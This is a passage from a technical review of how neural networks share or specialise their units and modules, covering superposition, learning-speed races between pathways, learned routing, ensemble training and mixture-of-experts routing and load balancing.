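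The shared features often formed regular shapes. In one shape, three features occupy a plane, with their directions 120 degrees apart. If one feature is active with strength $t$, the readings along the three directions are $t$, $-t/2$ and $-t/2$. The ReLU removes the negative readings, so recovery is exact. If all three are equally active, their contributions cancel, and no later layer can distinguish this case from one in which none is active.

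Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022), measure how much of a dimension each feature gets. If $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, its capacity is

$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j \langle w_i, w_j\rangle^2}$$

Each feature in the triangle has a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼), or two thirds. A feature stored opposite another on one unit has a capacity of one half, and a feature perpendicular to all others has a capacity of 1. The capacities can't add up to more than the number of dimensions.

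In the simplified model of Scherlis and colleagues, features with a kurtosis above 3 can share dimensions at the optimum, while those below 3 each get a whole dimension or none. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a centred variable divided by the square of its variance, and it is high when a variable is usually near its mean and occasionally far from it. An on-off feature has a kurtosis of 98 if it is active 1% of the time, and 3 if it is active about 21% of the time. Rarity also favours sharing in the one-unit example, but the limit there was 50%.

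The evidence from larger networks is less direct. Elhage and colleagues point out that InceptionV1, an image classifier, has more units with several meanings in its later layers, where features are rarer. This fits the toy models. Units in the first layers of language models are often extremely mixed, which also fits if the features there are rare. Neither observation shows that lack of room caused the mixing. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in larger networks too, but they were much less sure that features would form the same shapes or that training would follow the same course.

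How much room sharing saves depends on how the features are read back. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* reports a 2026 result by Garg and colleagues that reading all features back with one linear map requires a number of dimensions that grows nearly as the square of the number of features active at once. With a method that searches for the few features that best explain the activity, the number of dimensions needed is roughly proportional to the number of active features. Going from 10 active features to 20 therefore requires about four times as many dimensions with the linear map and about twice as many with the search.

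A network needs more units to compute with features than to store them. Adler and Shavit proved in 2024 that, for certain families of on-off functions, the number of dimensions a layer needs to store the results grows only with the logarithm of the number of functions. A network able to compute any set of functions from the family needs far more units, roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of functions. The saving in the one-unit example is therefore a poor guide to how many functions to expect a network to fit into the same units.

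### Why a shared pathway learns faster

Networks also share units when they have plenty of room, because a part that serves several tasks receives gradient from all of them. Suppose outputs A and B both need the same input $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1. One shared unit feeds both outputs, and each output also has a dedicated unit. Let $a$ be a unit's incoming weight, $b$ its outgoing weight and $e$ the part of each output that is still missing. Under gradient descent, the weights grow at these rates:

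$$\text{shared: } \dot a = 2be,\ \ \dot b = ae \qquad\qquad \text{dedicated: } \dot a = be,\ \ \dot b = ae$$

The gradient for the shared unit's incoming weight has a factor of 2 because the unit receives the errors of both outputs. If all weights start at 0.001, the shared unit eventually supplies 98.3% of each output and the dedicated units 1.7%. Its lead is small at first but compounds, and once the outputs are right, no error remains to train the dedicated units. If the weights start at 0.1, the lead has less time to compound, and the shares are 79% and 21%. Shenouda and colleagues showed that weight decay also favours merging these functions, but the difference in learning speed is enough to favour merging even without weight decay.

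In *The Neural Race Reduction*, Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) describe training as a race between pathways. They studied gated linear networks, which are linear except for gates that turn each unit or connection on or off depending on the input. Their network had $M$ input banks and $M$ output banks. Each of the $M^2$ routes from an input bank to an output bank was a separate task, but all the tasks required the same mapping.

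The network could solve the problem with a dedicated pathway for each route or with one hidden pathway shared by all of them. According to the equations of Saxe and colleagues, with ten input banks and ten output banks, the middle weights of the fully shared pathway learn 100 times as fast as those of a dedicated pathway, and the first and last weights learn ten times as fast.

Sharing also let the network perform tasks it had not been trained on. In one simulation with seven banks on each side, Saxe and colleagues trained 28 of the 49 routes, and the network performed the other 21 perfectly. Each input bank had learned to translate its input into a common internal code, and each output bank had learned to produce its output from that code. With ten banks, the network reliably learned the shared solution once training included about 40% of the routes, but with fewer routes the shared solution's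 speed advantage was too small for this to happen reliably.

Saxe and colleagues then tested this on real images. They applied rotations and permutations to the inputs and outputs of two image datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10, and treated each combination of an input change and an output change as a route, which gave 10,000 routes for MNIST and 1,600 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy on untrained routes again became nearly perfect once about 40% of the routes were trained. Networks with large starting weights did equally well on the trained routes but failed on the untrained ones, because each input bank kept its own random representation.

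Saxe and colleagues set the gates by hand, so their networks never had to learn where to send each signal. Csordás and colleagues, whose networks learned addition twice instead of sharing one adder, suspect that having to learn this routing prevented reuse. The two findings seem to conflict, but they are compatible if gradient descent favours sharing only where the routing already exists or is easy to learn.

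### When dedicated pathways learn faster

A shared pathway loses its advantage when its examples pull the weights in different directions. *Make Haste Slowly* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2025) gives a case with four examples. Each example has three inputs. The first two are each 1 or −1, and the answer is positive when they differ. The third is $\Delta$ for positive answers and $-\Delta$ for negative ones, so a network could use it alone.

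One solution has a pathway for both positive examples and another for both negative ones. The positive examples are $(1,-1,\Delta)$ and $(-1,1,\Delta)$. Their first two inputs cancel on average, so only $\Delta$ drives learning. The pathway covers half of the data, which gives its pattern a strength of $\Delta/2$. A pathway for a single example covers a quarter of the data, but nothing cancels, and its strength is $\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}/4$. The two strengths are equal when

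$$\frac{\Delta}{2} = \frac{\sqrt{2+\Delta^2}}{4}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta = \sqrt{2/3} \approx 0.82$$

Below this value, four dedicated pathways learn faster than two shared ones. Jarvis and colleagues trained ordinary ReLU networks with 128 hidden units and found that they behaved like the faster solution over a range of $\Delta$. The networks learned the more complicated rule even at values where the third input alone would have been enough. This is good evidence that learning speed determines which solution the networks reach here, and that the fastest solution is not always the one with the most sharing.

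### No unit for a single context

*Make Haste Slowly* also describes a task in which the input specifies an item and one of three contexts. Some of the item's properties belong in the answer in every context, and others in only one. A designer might expect a modular solution, with one part for the common properties and one for each context.

Jarvis and colleagues found a gated linear network whose training matched that of a ReLU network with one hidden layer. It had one pathway that was always active and three that were each active in two of the three contexts. No unit in the ReLU network worked in only one context. Each of the three partial pathways also produced outputs for properties that did not belong in the current context, and the other pathways cancelled these errors. Deleting one of these three would disrupt this cancellation in both contexts where it was active.

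Jarvis and colleagues explain this using the modes of the linear theory, which are paired patterns of inputs and outputs that a network learns at different speeds. Removing an input or output can't make a pathway's strongest mode any stronger, so a pathway that uses all of them learns at least as fast as one that doesn't. The proof then rules out most other arrangements. They simulated the last two, in which pathways are active in either one context or two, and the version with two contexts learned faster.

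The pattern held with four and five contexts, where each partial pathway was active in all contexts but one. It also largely held with a second hidden layer, although the timing then varied between runs. These tasks were all small and artificial, and the method is useful only when a few pathways are enough to describe the network.

Sharing units makes training faster in this task, but a modular network could have reached the same final loss. The shared code in the experiments of Saxe and colleagues had a more lasting benefit. It let the networks handle new combinations, because every route needed the same mapping. In the experiment with three handwritten digits, by contrast, sharing layers with a memorisation task made digit recognition much worse.

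### Sharing by accident

The third source of sharing, found by Lecomte and colleagues, is accidental: random starting weights lead several features to share one unit even though there is room to keep them separate. This could happen if weights grow in proportion to their size, because the unit with the largest starting weight for a feature would then tend to take over that feature, and one unit may start with the largest weight for two features. If the unit's weights for those features have opposite signs, a ReLU can recover both features unless they occur together, so gradient descent has little error to reduce by separating them.

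This suggests that adding units could help distinguish accidental sharing from sharing caused by a shortage of units. Sharing caused by a shortage should end once there are enough units for every feature to have its own, but accidental sharing declines only gradually. If 100 features were each assigned to a unit at random, it would take about 5,000 units to reduce the expected number of pairs sharing a unit to one.

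According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Lecomte and colleagues also observed the mechanism in trained models. It is unclear how much of the mixing in large language models comes from such accidents. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) adds that measurements of mixing can mislead, because a unit may seem to respond to several concepts when the inputs merely share a word form. For example, a unit that responds to "bank" in texts about money and about rivers may be detecting one word rather than mixing two functions.

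### The range of the variables

A ReLU unit can't output a negative number, so it needs an offset to carry a variable that goes below 0 without cutting part of it off. This offset can be smaller when each variable has its own unit. Suppose $x$ and $y$ each have mean 0 and range from −1 to 1. A unit that carries only $x$ needs an offset of 1, so it stores $x+1$. A unit that carries $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ needs an offset of $\sqrt2$ if $x$ and $y$ can both be −1 at the same time.

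Suppose $x$ and $y$ occur in all combinations, including both at −1 and either one at −1 with the other at 1. Mixed units for $(x+y)/\sqrt2$ and $(y-x)/\sqrt2$ then need offsets of $\sqrt2$ each. If each variable has variance $v$, the total mean squared activity is $2v+2$ for the separate units and $2v+4$ for the mixed ones. Anything in training that favours weak activity, such as a penalty on activity, will therefore favour separate units.

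Now suppose that $x$ and $y$ are never large at the same time, so that $|x|+|y|$ never exceeds 1. The separate units still need offsets of 1, but the mixed ones need only $1/\sqrt2$. The total for the mixed units falls to $2v+1$, which is less than the total for the separate units. The variables can be uncorrelated in both cases. Which arrangement has the lower total depends on which extreme combinations of $x$ and $y$ occur, however rarely.

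This calculation compares the two representations but doesn't show that gradient descent would find the more efficient one. It also covers only how units store two variables, so it doesn't rule out a module relying on redundant inputs, as the colour network did when colour and shape always agreed.

### Unequal starting weights

Starting weights can also produce specialisation, for much the same reason that they produce accidental sharing. Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, use the word in a narrower sense than this report's: one unit carries the whole of a feature while the others stay inactive. They analyse a linear network with two hidden units and one output. Each unit has a vector of incoming weights $w$ and one outgoing weight $h$, and the difference

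$$\lambda = h^2 - \|w\|^2$$

stays constant throughout training, because gradient descent changes $h^2$ and $\|w\|^2$ at the same rate. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the speed of learning depends on

$$k = \sqrt{4s^2 + \lambda^2}$$

where $s$ is the strength of the connection between inputs and output in the data. With $s=1$, a balanced unit has a $k$ of 2, and a unit with $\lambda = 3$ has a $k$ of 3.6. If the faster unit finishes before the slower one has begun to learn, no error remains and the slower unit stays idle.

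Jarvis, Lee and colleagues tested this on "student" networks that learn to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. Earlier work had found that students with S-shaped activation functions specialised and that ReLU students did not. By choosing the starting weights, they got ReLU students to specialise and S-shaped students not to. The strongest influence on specialisation was how unequal the outgoing weights were at the start.

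They also trained a β-VAE on images of simple three-dimensional shapes. A β-VAE is a network that compresses images into a few numbers, under a penalty that encourages those numbers to vary independently. Smaller starting weights in the early layers, with correspondingly larger ones in the last layer of the encoder, gave higher scores for separating the properties of the images and hardly changed the quality of the rebuilt images. Because the penalty already encouraged separation, the experiment shows that starting weights can strengthen such an effect, but it is weaker evidence that they can produce separation on their own.

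Specialisation helped when a student had to learn a second task without forgetting the first. Elastic weight consolidation penalises changes to each weight according to its importance for the earlier task. In a specialised student, it could protect the unit used for the first task and leave the idle one free for the second, so error stayed low on both tasks. In an unspecialised student, all the units were equally important to the first task, so a strong penalty prevented the student from learning the second task and a weak one let it forget the first.

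Still, a head start doesn't ensure that different functions get different units. That requires a different unit to be ahead for each function, which random starting weights only sometimes produce.

### Parallel pathways with several layers

Missing connections can make specialisation more likely. In *Learning dynamics of deep linear networks with multiple pathways*, Shi, Shea-Brown and Buice (2022) studied linear networks with parallel pathways. All pathways receive the same input, and the network adds up their outputs, but no connections run between their hidden layers. The paper examines whether the pathways share each mode of the data or one pathway takes it over.

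A simplified version shows why the number of layers matters. Let each pathway be a chain of $D$ equal weights $p$, so that it contributes $p^D$ to the output. The slope for each weight contains the product of the other weights in its chain, so $p$ grows at a rate proportional to $p^{D-1}$. Suppose the weights start at 0.11 in one pathway and 0.10 in the other, and the two contributions must sum to 1.

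| Layers of weights in each pathway | Final share, starting at 0.11 | Final share, starting at 0.10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 55% | 45% |
| 3 | 87% | 13% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

With two layers, both pathways grow by the same percentage at every moment, so the ratio between them stays the same. With more layers, larger weights grow by a larger percentage, so a small initial difference determines which pathway dominates.

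This is consistent with the argument that nothing in a linear network favors separate units. A network with two layers of weights has only one hidden layer, and the division of its units into pathways is arbitrary because any rotation of the units works equally well. With more hidden layers, most rotations that mix the pathways would require connections between the pathways, and the network has none.

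In simulations, Shi and colleagues trained two pathways with 1,000 units per hidden layer to connect eight items with 15 properties. The pathways shared the modes fairly evenly when they had two layers of weights, but with seven layers, each of the strongest modes was concentrated in one pathway. The trend was the same with ReLU and tanh units, which the theory doesn't cover. All of these simulations used the same small dataset.

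Shi and colleagues compare their result with AlexNet, an early image classifier that its developers had split between two processors. One half came to respond largely to colour and the other largely to texture. But a designer can't count on such a division. In the simulations, which pathway took over a given mode depended on the random starting weights, and under the theory, different modes need not go to different pathways. If two functions each land in one of two pathways independently and at random, they end up in the same pathway half of the time.

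## Do modules laid out by a designer take on their intended functions?

Modules trained together on a single loss usually take on their intended functions only in part. In controlled tests, modules specialised well when very few connections ran between them, when each was too small to do the whole job, or when the designer chose which module handled each input. When the division of labour had to be learned, it was generally worse than the modules were capable of.

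### Two modules and two digits

Jarvis and colleagues proved that completely splitting the inputs and outputs of a linear network keeps two functions separate. Few real systems allow such a split, because their modules have to exchange information. Béna and Goodman measured how much information modules can exchange and still specialise.

Their network has two recurrent modules of 25 units each, with dense connections inside each module. In the main test, each module receives an image of one handwritten digit. If the digits are both odd or both even, the network must name one particular digit of the pair, and otherwise it must name the other. The task suits a modular solution because each module can recognise its own digit and pass on a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

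Béna and Goodman varied the fraction $p$ of possible connections between the modules, from a single connection in each direction to all 625. They measured specialisation in three ways. For the first, called probing, they froze the trained network and trained a small separate network to identify one of the digits from the output of one module. They rescaled the accuracy so that chance is 0 and perfection is 1, then subtracted the result for one digit from the result for the other.

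In the intended solution, a module encodes its own digit and only the parity of the other. A probe can then identify the module's own digit every time and the other digit one time in five, since five digits share each parity. The rescaled accuracies are 1 and (0.2 − 0.1)/0.9 = 0.11, and the module's score is the difference, 0.89. A module that encodes both digits scores 0.

For the second measure, Béna and Goodman train one readout on both modules to identify the digits, then silence one module and see which digit is identified less accurately. For the third, they hold one digit fixed, vary the other, and measure how similar a module's activity stays. All three measures broadly agreed. Specialisation was weak even when $Q$, the modularity score for wiring, exceeded 0.4 out of a maximum of 0.5, and it rose sharply only as $Q$ approached that maximum.

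### One bit and 69 connections

The wiring score doesn't measure how much information the remaining connections can carry. A $Q$ of 0.4 still leaves about 69 of the 625 possible connections in each direction (11%) to carry a one-bit message, the digit's parity. Each connection carries a continuous number, and the network runs for several time steps, so the connections can easily carry the digit's identity as well. This extra information doesn't increase the loss, so the gradient doesn't push the network to remove it.

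An earlier version of the experiment shows why a designer should count the connections between modules instead of relying on a percentage. Béna and Goodman used 100 units per module, and two of their three measures began to rise only when $Q$ exceeded 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the connections present. One percent is 100 connections in each direction between modules of that size, but only about six between modules of 25 units.

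These results may overstate how mixed the functions are. Probing and silencing both rely on a newly trained readout, so they show where information about a digit is available, but not whether the network's own answers depend on it. A module could hold information about the other digit without using it, just as the networks of Saha and colleagues held information about motion direction that they did not use.

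### What else made the modules specialise

When each module had its own input, specialisation depended mainly on the number of connections between the modules, and having fewer connections encouraged it. When both modules received both digits, module size mattered most. The modules specialised once a single module had too few units to recognise both digits, though less than they did with separate inputs.

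Specialisation also depended on how the network produced its output. In one version, each module gave its own answer and the network used the one with the largest value. One module often made most of the decisions, which required it to recognise both digits. Béna and Goodman point out that one module deciding while the other supplies context could count as a division of labour, although their measures don't detect it. The modules specialised more when they shared a readout, and also when a narrow layer of five units came before the readout.

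The modules specialised little when the two digits were often equal, because each digit then provided much information about the other. Part of this effect may come from how specialisation was measured. If the digits are equal in half of the examples used for training and testing, a probe on a module that recognises only its own digit will identify the other digit correctly at least half the time. The module's score then falls from 1 to about 0.56, even though the module has not changed. Using letters from separate sets for the two modules strengthened specialisation.

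Specialisation also changed while the network was running. With constant images and many connections, it dropped as soon as the modules began to communicate and then stayed level. With noisy images it kept falling, because each new step brought useful information to exchange. When the digits appeared at random times, a module whose own digit had not yet appeared began to specialise in the other one. Testing such a network at different time steps could therefore lead to different conclusions about how specialised its modules are.

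Predefined modules can mix functions even when the subtasks are separate. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes networks with two predefined groups of units and two independent things to remember. Without an added penalty on the information that the groups shared, the units developed mixed responses.

### One module for each rule

The modules of Béna and Goodman had fixed places in the network. Many modular systems also have to learn which module should handle which input, a choice known as routing. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, tested routing on artificial tasks for which they knew the right division.

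In the simplest task, each example consists of two numbers and a label that names a rule, and each rule is a different weighted sum of the numbers. Other versions used rules suited to recurrent networks and to attention. Mittal and colleagues trained about 20,000 models on tasks with 2 to 32 rules and gave each modular system as many modules as there were rules. They compared four systems:

| System | What determines each module's contribution |
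|---|---|
| Undivided | There is only one network |
| Learned routing | A confidence that each module computes from the numbers and the label |
| Routing on the label | A learned function of the label alone |
| Correct routing | The label, with one module assigned to each rule |

Correct routing performed best in most of the comparisons and also trained faster. Its benefit grew with the number of rules. Learned routing generally beat the undivided network, but often only slightly, and with few rules the undivided network sometimes did as well or better. Routing on the label alone helped but still performed much worse than correct routing, so the distracting effect of the two numbers was only part of the difficulty.

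Mittal and colleagues prove that, given enough capacity, the other three systems can compute everything the correctly routed system can. They also generated new examples at every training step, which rules out a shortage of data. The gap therefore appears to come from training. However, Mittal and colleagues did not tune the training settings for each system, and better settings might have narrowed the gap.

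They scored the division of labour in two main ways. *Collapse* means that some modules go unused. With $R$ equally common rules and $R$ modules, one version of the score is $1 - R\,p_{\min}$, where $p_{\min}$ is the average contribution of the least used module. *Specialisation* concerns how closely modules match rules. One of its scores is

$$1 - \frac{I(\text{module};\text{rule})}{\log R}$$

where $I$ is the mutual information, the amount that knowing the rule reveals about which module is active. Lower is better for both. Three ways of routing four rules show why one score is not enough:

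| Routing | Collapse | Specialisation score |
|---|---|---|
| Each rule has its own module | 0 | 0 |
| Every module contributes equally to every rule | 0 | 1 |
| Two rules share a module and one module is idle | 1 | 0.25 |

Systems that learned their own routing had both faults, and both got worse as the number of rules grew. They specialised better than systems with random routing, but far from perfectly.

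### Why learned routing settles for less

A small example shows that a perfect answer doesn't require a perfect division. Suppose one rule is $x_1 + x_2$ and the other is $x_1 - x_2$. A designer would expect one module to add and the other to subtract. But let module 1 compute $x_1 + 3x_2$ and module 2 compute $x_1 - x_2$. For the first rule, the router mixes them equally:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 + 3x_2) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_1 - x_2) = x_1 + x_2$$

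For the second rule, it uses module 2 alone. Both answers are exact, so the loss is zero. But neither module adds, and removing module 2 ruins the answers for both rules. The specialisation score is 0.69, much closer to the score for random routing than to the score for the intended division.

The gradient also explains how a module can go unused. If the output is $\hat y = \sum_m p_m \hat y_m$ and the error is $e$, the correction to module $m$ is proportional to $p_m e$. A module with $p_m = 0.6$ receives three times as large a correction as one with $p_m = 0.2$. The module with the larger correction improves faster, which pushes the router to use it more. In the systems of Mittal and colleagues, every module also receives the rule label, so a module that takes the lead can learn several rules by itself.

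*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* gives a similar account of collapse and tests a remedy. The method divides a layer of an image classifier into modules and, for each image, lets only the most active module pass on its output. One added loss term favours a clear winner for each image, and another favours equal use of the modules over many images. With four modules in the second of three hidden layers, the mutual information between an image's class and its module rose from 0.04 to 0.65, out of a maximum of 1.39. Accuracy on 100 classes fell by about one percentage point, to 57.8%.

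That is good evidence that different classes use different modules. The ablation results are less clear. When the researchers removed a module, accuracy fell by 22.4 points on the classes that mainly used it and by 11.4 points on the others, a gap of 11.0. When they ran the same test on an ordinary network cut into blocks, the gap was 10.6. The damage was somewhat more selective in relative terms, since a module's own classes lost 2.0 times as much accuracy as the others, compared with 1.5 times in the ordinary network. In the third hidden layer, the method did better on both measures, with a gap of 18.2 points against 6.8.

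The modules also had to work alone during training to work alone later. A control network was trained with the same added terms shaping the modules' activity, but with all modules active throughout. Different modules became more active for different classes, but the modules had learned to rely on each other, and accuracy dropped when only one was left active.

### Networks assembled from named parts

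A designer can avoid learned routing by specifying which modules to use and how to connect them. Neural module networks do this separately for each question. For the question "Is there a cup to the left of the plate?" about a photograph, one module is meant to find cups, another to find plates, and a third to use their outputs to check whether a cup is to the left of the plate. The pattern of connections is called the *layout*, and the way the modules are created is called the *parametrization*.

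*Systematic Generalization* (2018) found that such networks handle new combinations better than other neural models when their layout and parametrization are chosen appropriately. Choosing them takes a lot of knowledge about the domain, which has hindered wider use of these networks, so researchers have also tried to learn the layout or the parametrization from data.

*How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021) compared module networks with two undivided models, FiLM and MAC, on SQOOP, a set of questions about images. The module networks again generalised better to new combinations. But the comparison was uneven, because the module networks received the best layout for every question, while the undivided models had to infer what to do from the question. Like the results for Mittal and colleagues' correctly routed system, these results show how much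 a correct division can help when someone supplies it.

Even a correct layout doesn't ensure that the modules do what their names suggest, since the loss depends only on the final yes or no. Suppose the "find cup" module marks everything in the photograph except the cup, and the "left of" module learns to interpret its inputs the same way. The answers are still correct, but an engineer who inspects the first module's output will misread it. Using a module in many layouts limits the formats its output can take, since every module that receives the output must be able to use the same format, but that format still need not match the module's name.

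### The same networks under a shared or separate loss

The experiments so far make it hard to separate the effect of the shared loss from the effects of wiring and routing. Ensembles allow a more direct test. An ensemble is a set of networks that each attempt the whole task, with their outputs combined, for example by averaging. An engineer can change only the loss, either training each network on its own loss or training them all on the loss of the combined output.

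Webb, Reynolds and colleagues (2019), in *To Ensemble or Not Ensemble*, blended the two. In their loss, the combined answer has weight $\lambda$ and the average of the separate losses has weight $1-\lambda$. With $M$ networks, the slope of the loss with respect to the output of network $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{M}\Big((1-\lambda)\,\hat y_j + \lambda\,\bar y - y\Big)$$

where $\hat y_j$ is that network's prediction, $\bar y$ is the ensemble's prediction and $y$ is the right answer.

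Suppose the right answer is 1 and two networks predict 3 and −1, so their average is right. With separate losses ($\lambda = 0$), the bracket is 2 for the first network and −2 for the second, so training corrects both. With only the shared loss ($\lambda = 1$), the bracket is zero for both, so each network can stay wrong indefinitely as long as the other cancels its error. Removing either network then exposes the other's error.

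At $\lambda = 0.99$, the brackets are 0.02 and −0.02. By Webb and colleagues' calculation, the ensemble's common error then shrinks 100 times as fast as the disagreements between the networks, but the disagreements still shrink. Giving the separate losses a 1% share should therefore be enough to make each network useful by itself if training lasts long enough.

Webb and colleagues trained an ensemble of 256 tiny networks, each with four hidden units, to classify pictures of clothing. When they trained it with the shared loss alone, accuracy fell rapidly as they switched off some of the networks. At $\lambda = 0.99$, the full ensemble was just as accurate as under the shared loss alone, and it stayed accurate with more than half of its networks switched off. Training the networks separately also made the ensemble robust, but much less accurate, with an error of 16.3%. A single network with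 the same number of weights had an error of 10.2%. The ensemble came closest to that at $\lambda = 0.95$, with an error of 10.3%.

With larger networks, the shared loss reduced accuracy. Webb and colleagues trained ensembles of DenseNets, a strong type of image classifier, to distinguish 100 classes. The table gives the ensembles' error rates.

| Weight of the shared loss | 16 smaller networks | 8 medium networks | 4 larger networks |
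|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 19.9% | 17.8% |
| 0.5 | 23.5% | 20.0% | 18.8% |
| 0.9 | 25.9% | 22.4% | 20.3% |
| 1 | 29.6% | 25.7% | 22.1% |

When the DenseNets were trained only on the shared loss, one came to perform well by itself while the others performed poorly. The network with the lowest error after three passes through the data dominated at the end. This resembles the collapse of learned routing, although these ensembles had no router. As in the race between pathways, the first network to fit the data leaves little error for the others to learn from. Tiny networks did not show this effect, presumably because none could fit the data alone.

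Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) extended the comparison to ImageNet, a much larger set of images, in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*. In all eight ensembles they tried, separate training gave higher accuracy, by 4 to 14 percentage points. The "collusion" in the title is the cancelling of errors in the example above. They measured it as the networks' average loss minus the ensemble's loss, which is 4 − 0 = 4 for the predictions 3 and −1.

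On four datasets with numerical answers, this difference grew sharply as the loss approached the fully shared one. About half of it was constant offsets, with some networks always too high and others always too low. Removing a few networks did much more damage after training on the shared loss than after separate training. Jeffares and colleagues also found a wider gap between training and test performance under the shared loss, which suggests that the networks' errors cancelled less well on new examples.

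These experiments show that a shared loss can make modules depend on each other even when they share no weights or connections. If we leave out the common input and the final averaging, the wiring of the 256 tiny networks has a $Q$ of 0.996, the highest possible for 256 equal groups. The experiments don't test whether different functions end up in different modules, because all members of an ensemble have the same job.

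### Starting each module on the right inputs

If a designer knows the form of the division but not its details, a good starting point can help. In *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024) studied tasks whose answer is a sum of several functions, each of which depends on only a small part of the input or on one combination of the input's numbers. Their modular network has the same form. Each module receives a few numbers computed from the full input, and the network adds the modules' outputs.

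A modular network could need far less data than an undivided one. To cover five input numbers at ten values each, an undivided network might need examples of all $10^5$ combinations. Five modules that each depend on one number have only 50 values to cover in total. Boopathy and colleagues show, in a simplified model that treats networks as linear in their weights, that the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the size of the input for an undivided network but does not grow for a modular one that fits the task.

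Ordinary training did not produce this saving. On a task made of sine waves, each varying along a different direction in the input, a modular network with random starting weights did worse than an undivided network. Its structure matched the task, but gradient descent had trouble finding the right directions.

Boopathy and colleagues therefore choose each module's starting direction before the main training, looking for directions along which small weights are enough to fit the data. Suppose the correct output is the first of two input numbers, so (1, 0) should give 1 and (0, 1) should give 0. Along the correct direction, these inputs lie 1 apart, and a slope of 1 fits both. Along a direction 40 degrees away, they lie at 0.77 and 0.64, so the module's output must rise from 0 to 1 over a distance of 0.12, which takes a slope of about 8 and therefore larger weights. They use gradient descent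 to reduce the size of the required weights, which turns the direction towards the correct one, and then train the whole network as usual.

With this start, the modules' directions closely matched the true ones before the main training began. The network needed fewer examples than either alternative and performed nearly as well as a network that received the true directions. On inputs made of several small photographs, each module became sensitive to a single photograph. The network could classify combinations of classes that had not occurred in training.

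The advantage of the new starting weights was less certain when the modules depended on distances in the input instead of directions. The test loss was 1.30 for the undivided network, 0.56 for the modular network with random starting weights and 0.39 for the modular network with the new starting weights. The last two differ by 0.16, which is about the standard error of that difference over five trials. The modular form accounted for most of the improvement, and the new starting weights may have added little.

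The method also leaves much of the design to the engineer, who has to know roughly how many modules the task needs and that their outputs should be added, and has to choose a measure of similarity between inputs that suits the task's structure. Even then, the number of examples needed grew with the size of the input, contrary to the theory. Boopathy and colleagues attribute this growth to the difficulty of training modular networks on large inputs.

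## Do the experts in mixture-of-experts models specialise?

Experts in large language models receive different kinds of text and add different things to the output, but removing an expert rarely removes exactly one ability. A mixture-of-experts layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a learned router that sends each input to a few of them. Mittal and colleagues also used learned routing, but in far smaller systems. Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) note in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that every model with a known architecture in one public top-ten ranking used such layers.

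"Specialise" can mean several things. Two experts could receive different inputs and still compute the same function, or compute different functions without either being solely responsible for any ability.

### From scores to corrections

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, a list of numbers $x$ represents the token. The router computes a score $r_i$ for every expert as a weighted sum of those numbers. The few experts with the highest scores process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs:

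$$g_i = \frac{e^{r_i}}{\sum_{j\in S} e^{r_j}}, \qquad y = \sum_{i\in S} g_i\,E_i(x)$$

Here $S$ is the set of selected experts, $E_i(x)$ is the output of expert $i$, and $g_i$ is its weight in the sum. The model doesn't run the other experts for this token.

Suppose that each of four experts returns a single number, the router selects two of them, and the right answer is 1. With the scores and outputs below, the layer returns 0.49, so the error $e$ is −0.51. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to a selected expert's output is $g_i e$, and its slope with respect to that expert's score is $g_i e\,(E_i - y)$.

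| Expert | Score | Weight | Output | Slope for output | Slope for score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.73 | 0.6 | −0.37 | −0.04 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.27 | 0.2 | −0.14 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | not computed | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | not computed | 0 | 0 |

Gradient descent corrects expert 1 most and also raises its score, because its output was closer to the right answer than the mixture was. Experts 3 and 4 learn nothing from this token, even if one of them would have done better. (Some models compute the weights over all experts before selecting. The scores of unselected experts then receive a small correction, but the experts themselves still receive none.)

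### How an early lead grows

The feedback that left modules unused in small systems with learned routing can be more extreme in mixture-of-experts models. *Robust Experts* (2025) points out that some experts may never receive any gradient if the router initially gives them too low a probability for every input.

*Routing in Gradient Space* (2026) reduces this feedback to a simple model. Let $p$ be the share of inputs that goes to the first of two experts, and $d$ its lead in skill. In suitable units,

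$$\dot d = 2p - 1, \qquad \dot p = p\,(1-p)\,d$$

Each of the two experts improves at a rate proportional to its share of the inputs, and the router shifts inputs towards the better one. If the experts start equally skilled but the first gets 51% of the inputs, its share takes 4.3 units of time to reach 60% and only 3.7 more to reach 99%. This concentration of nearly all inputs on one expert is called router collapse.

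The model treats all inputs as alike. If some inputs suited the second expert better, the router might keep sending them there, so collapse isn't inevitable. Designers guard against collapse anyway, because idle experts waste parameters and, as the *Sigma-MoE-Tiny Technical Report* (2025) explains, uneven loads slow training when the experts are spread over many processors.

### The pressure towards equal use

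The usual safeguard is a load-balancing loss, which designers add to the loss for predicting text:

$$L_{\mathrm{bal}} = n\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i\,P_i$$

The load-balancing loss is $n\sum_i f_i P_i$, where $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens sent to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability the router gives that expert. Suppose each token goes to one of four experts and $P_i$ equals $f_i$. If all four are used equally, the loss is 4 × 4 × (¼ × ¼) = 1. If one expert takes 70% of the tokens and the others take 10% each, it is 2.08. Because $f_i$ changes in jumps, it has no useful slope, and the gradient acts through $P_i$ instead. The slope of the loss with respect to $P_i$ is $nf_i$, which in the uneven case is 2.8 for the popular expert and 0.4 for each of the others, so training lowers the popular expert's probability.

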